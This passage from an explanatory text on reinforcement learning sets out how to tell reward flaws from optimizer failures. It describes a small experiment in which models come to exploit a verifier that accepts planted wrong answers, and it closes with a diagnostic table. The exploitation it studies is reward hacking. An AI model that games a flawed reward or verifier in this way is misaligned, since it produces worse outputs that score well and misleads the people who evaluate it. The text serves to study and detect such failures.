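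The check covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label. Further training can create new failures. Choosing what to compare also requires judgement about which outcomes the policy can trade for others. On the drawer task, comparing wrong-drawer failures only with successes would have missed the problem, because the figure for those failures (0.61) is lower than the figure for successes (0.64).

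### When both are at fault

A flawed reward may do little damage under one optimizer and a great deal under another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a model so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model learned 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the verifier accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer.

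The verifier's flaw is an objective error, but theory predicts how far the model should exploit it. The exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a problem by the same factor. The wrong answer's share of the accepted probability should therefore stay at its starting value, about 13% on average, and any change in that share comes from the optimizer.

Training did depart from it. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all the problems shared one accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, with large differences between seeds. Tripling the learning rate in the shared-answer case raised the share by 60 percentage points from its starting level, but when each problem had its own copy of the model, the share fell by 9 points.

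The copies differ because a model that uses the same weights for all the problems carries what it learns on one over to the others. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. Training on the other problems therefore counteracts a wrong answer that only one problem accepts, but not one that all of them accept.

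Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both shared and scattered wrong answers. One repair removed the shared answer, and the other removed an equal number of scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, true accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared answer than after removing the scattered ones. The difference was only 6 points when every problem had its own parameters, so most of it depended on the flaw and the optimizer together. The model had about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the wrong answers, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

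Changing one thing at a time can mislead when causes interact. In the earlier example with three programs, fixing the tests or improving the optimizer could each lead to the complete solution, so each repair would seem to identify the whole cause. A fuller experiment tests all four combinations of old and new reward with old and new optimizer. If only the old reward with the old optimizer fails, either repair is enough and the failure has no single cause.

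The reward and the optimizer may already depend on each other when testing begins. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked research teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. A reward chosen this way may compensate for the weaknesses of one algorithm, so a better algorithm could seem to break a working system.

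Verma (2026) writes that "the optimizer is rarely the problem" in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors. The book lists six more likely causes, each with a quick test: the data, the reward, the evaluation, faults where software components meet, infrastructure, and settings. For example, a starting success rate near 0% or 100% leaves the model almost nothing to learn from, and a training reward that rises while task performance falls suggests a bad reward.

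Part of this disagreement is about terminology. The book's faults include new weights that never reach the inference engine and a KL penalty placed in the loss instead of the reward. Both leave R unchanged, so they count as optimizer errors here even if the algorithm on paper is correct.

Verma also describes six successive attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model on software bugs. The first collapsed within 30 steps. A new clipping rule and a small KL penalty stopped the collapse, but the model still learned poorly. Later runs exposed a bias related to answer length, then a training set that was too small, and then a bad learning-rate schedule. The last run was stable but stopped improving, apparently because the bugs were too hard for the model. Anyone who judged the first fix by final performance might have discarded it, although it had corrected a real fault.

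### Without a better output or a second run

The verification test needs an output that someone knows to be better. Cases of over-optimization often provide one, because if quality fell during training, an earlier version of the system produced better outputs. A team can calculate R exactly for early and late outputs. If the early outputs score higher, the optimizer moved away from outputs with higher R. If the late outputs score higher, R rewarded the drop in quality.

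This requires judges who can recognize a better output, even if they couldn't produce one themselves. On tasks beyond human skill, judges may be unable to tell which output is better. A team could add problems with known solutions, or tasks whose results a simulator can check, but R may be accurate on those and wrong on problems where nobody knows the answer. The team could still detect some optimizer errors, because comparing S with R doesn't require V, but objective errors would be much harder to find.

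Compute limits the tests that involve training. Running the four combinations of reward and optimizer with three seeds each takes 12 complete runs, and few teams can repeat their largest runs that many times. Verma treats three seeds as a minimum and warns that three may be too few to tell whether a difference of two or three percentage points is real.

Smaller models take less compute but may give a different answer. Pan and colleagues saw the sudden drops only above a certain network size, and in the multiplication experiment the learning rate alone could determine whether a wrong answer became less or more common. It therefore makes sense to re-score stored outputs first, then collect new ones from the initial policy, and train again only if the cause is still unclear.

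| Test | Result | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Score a known better output with R | R prefers the better output | The optimizer missed it, but R's highest-scoring output may still be bad |
| | R prefers the worse output, or they tie | R is wrong about this pair, and the optimizer may also have fallen short |
| Calculate the best policy under R | It is good, but the system didn't find it | Optimizer error |
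| | It is bad | Objective error |
| Swap the optimizer and keep R | R rises | The old optimizer fell short |
| | R stays the same and V rises | R probably doesn't distinguish the two outcomes |
| Make the optimizer more exact | R and V both rise | The approximation did harm, but still stronger optimization may lower V |
| | R rises and V falls | Objective error |
| Re-score on fresh examples | The score drops | Selection luck had inflated S |
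| | The score holds up | Selection luck was small, but the marking rule may be wrong |
| Swap in a trusted reward and keep the optimizer | The failure disappears | The old reward contributed, though another optimizer might have exploited it less |
| | The failure remains | The old reward is not the only cause |
| Score the initial policy's own failures | One type outscores the attempts it could replace | Training will probably make that failure more common |
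| | No type does | Training is unlikely to favour the labeled failures, but new ones may appear |
| Run all four combinations of old and new reward and optimizer | Only the two old versions together fail | The causes interact, and either repair is enough |
| | Only the two new versions together succeed | Both need repair |
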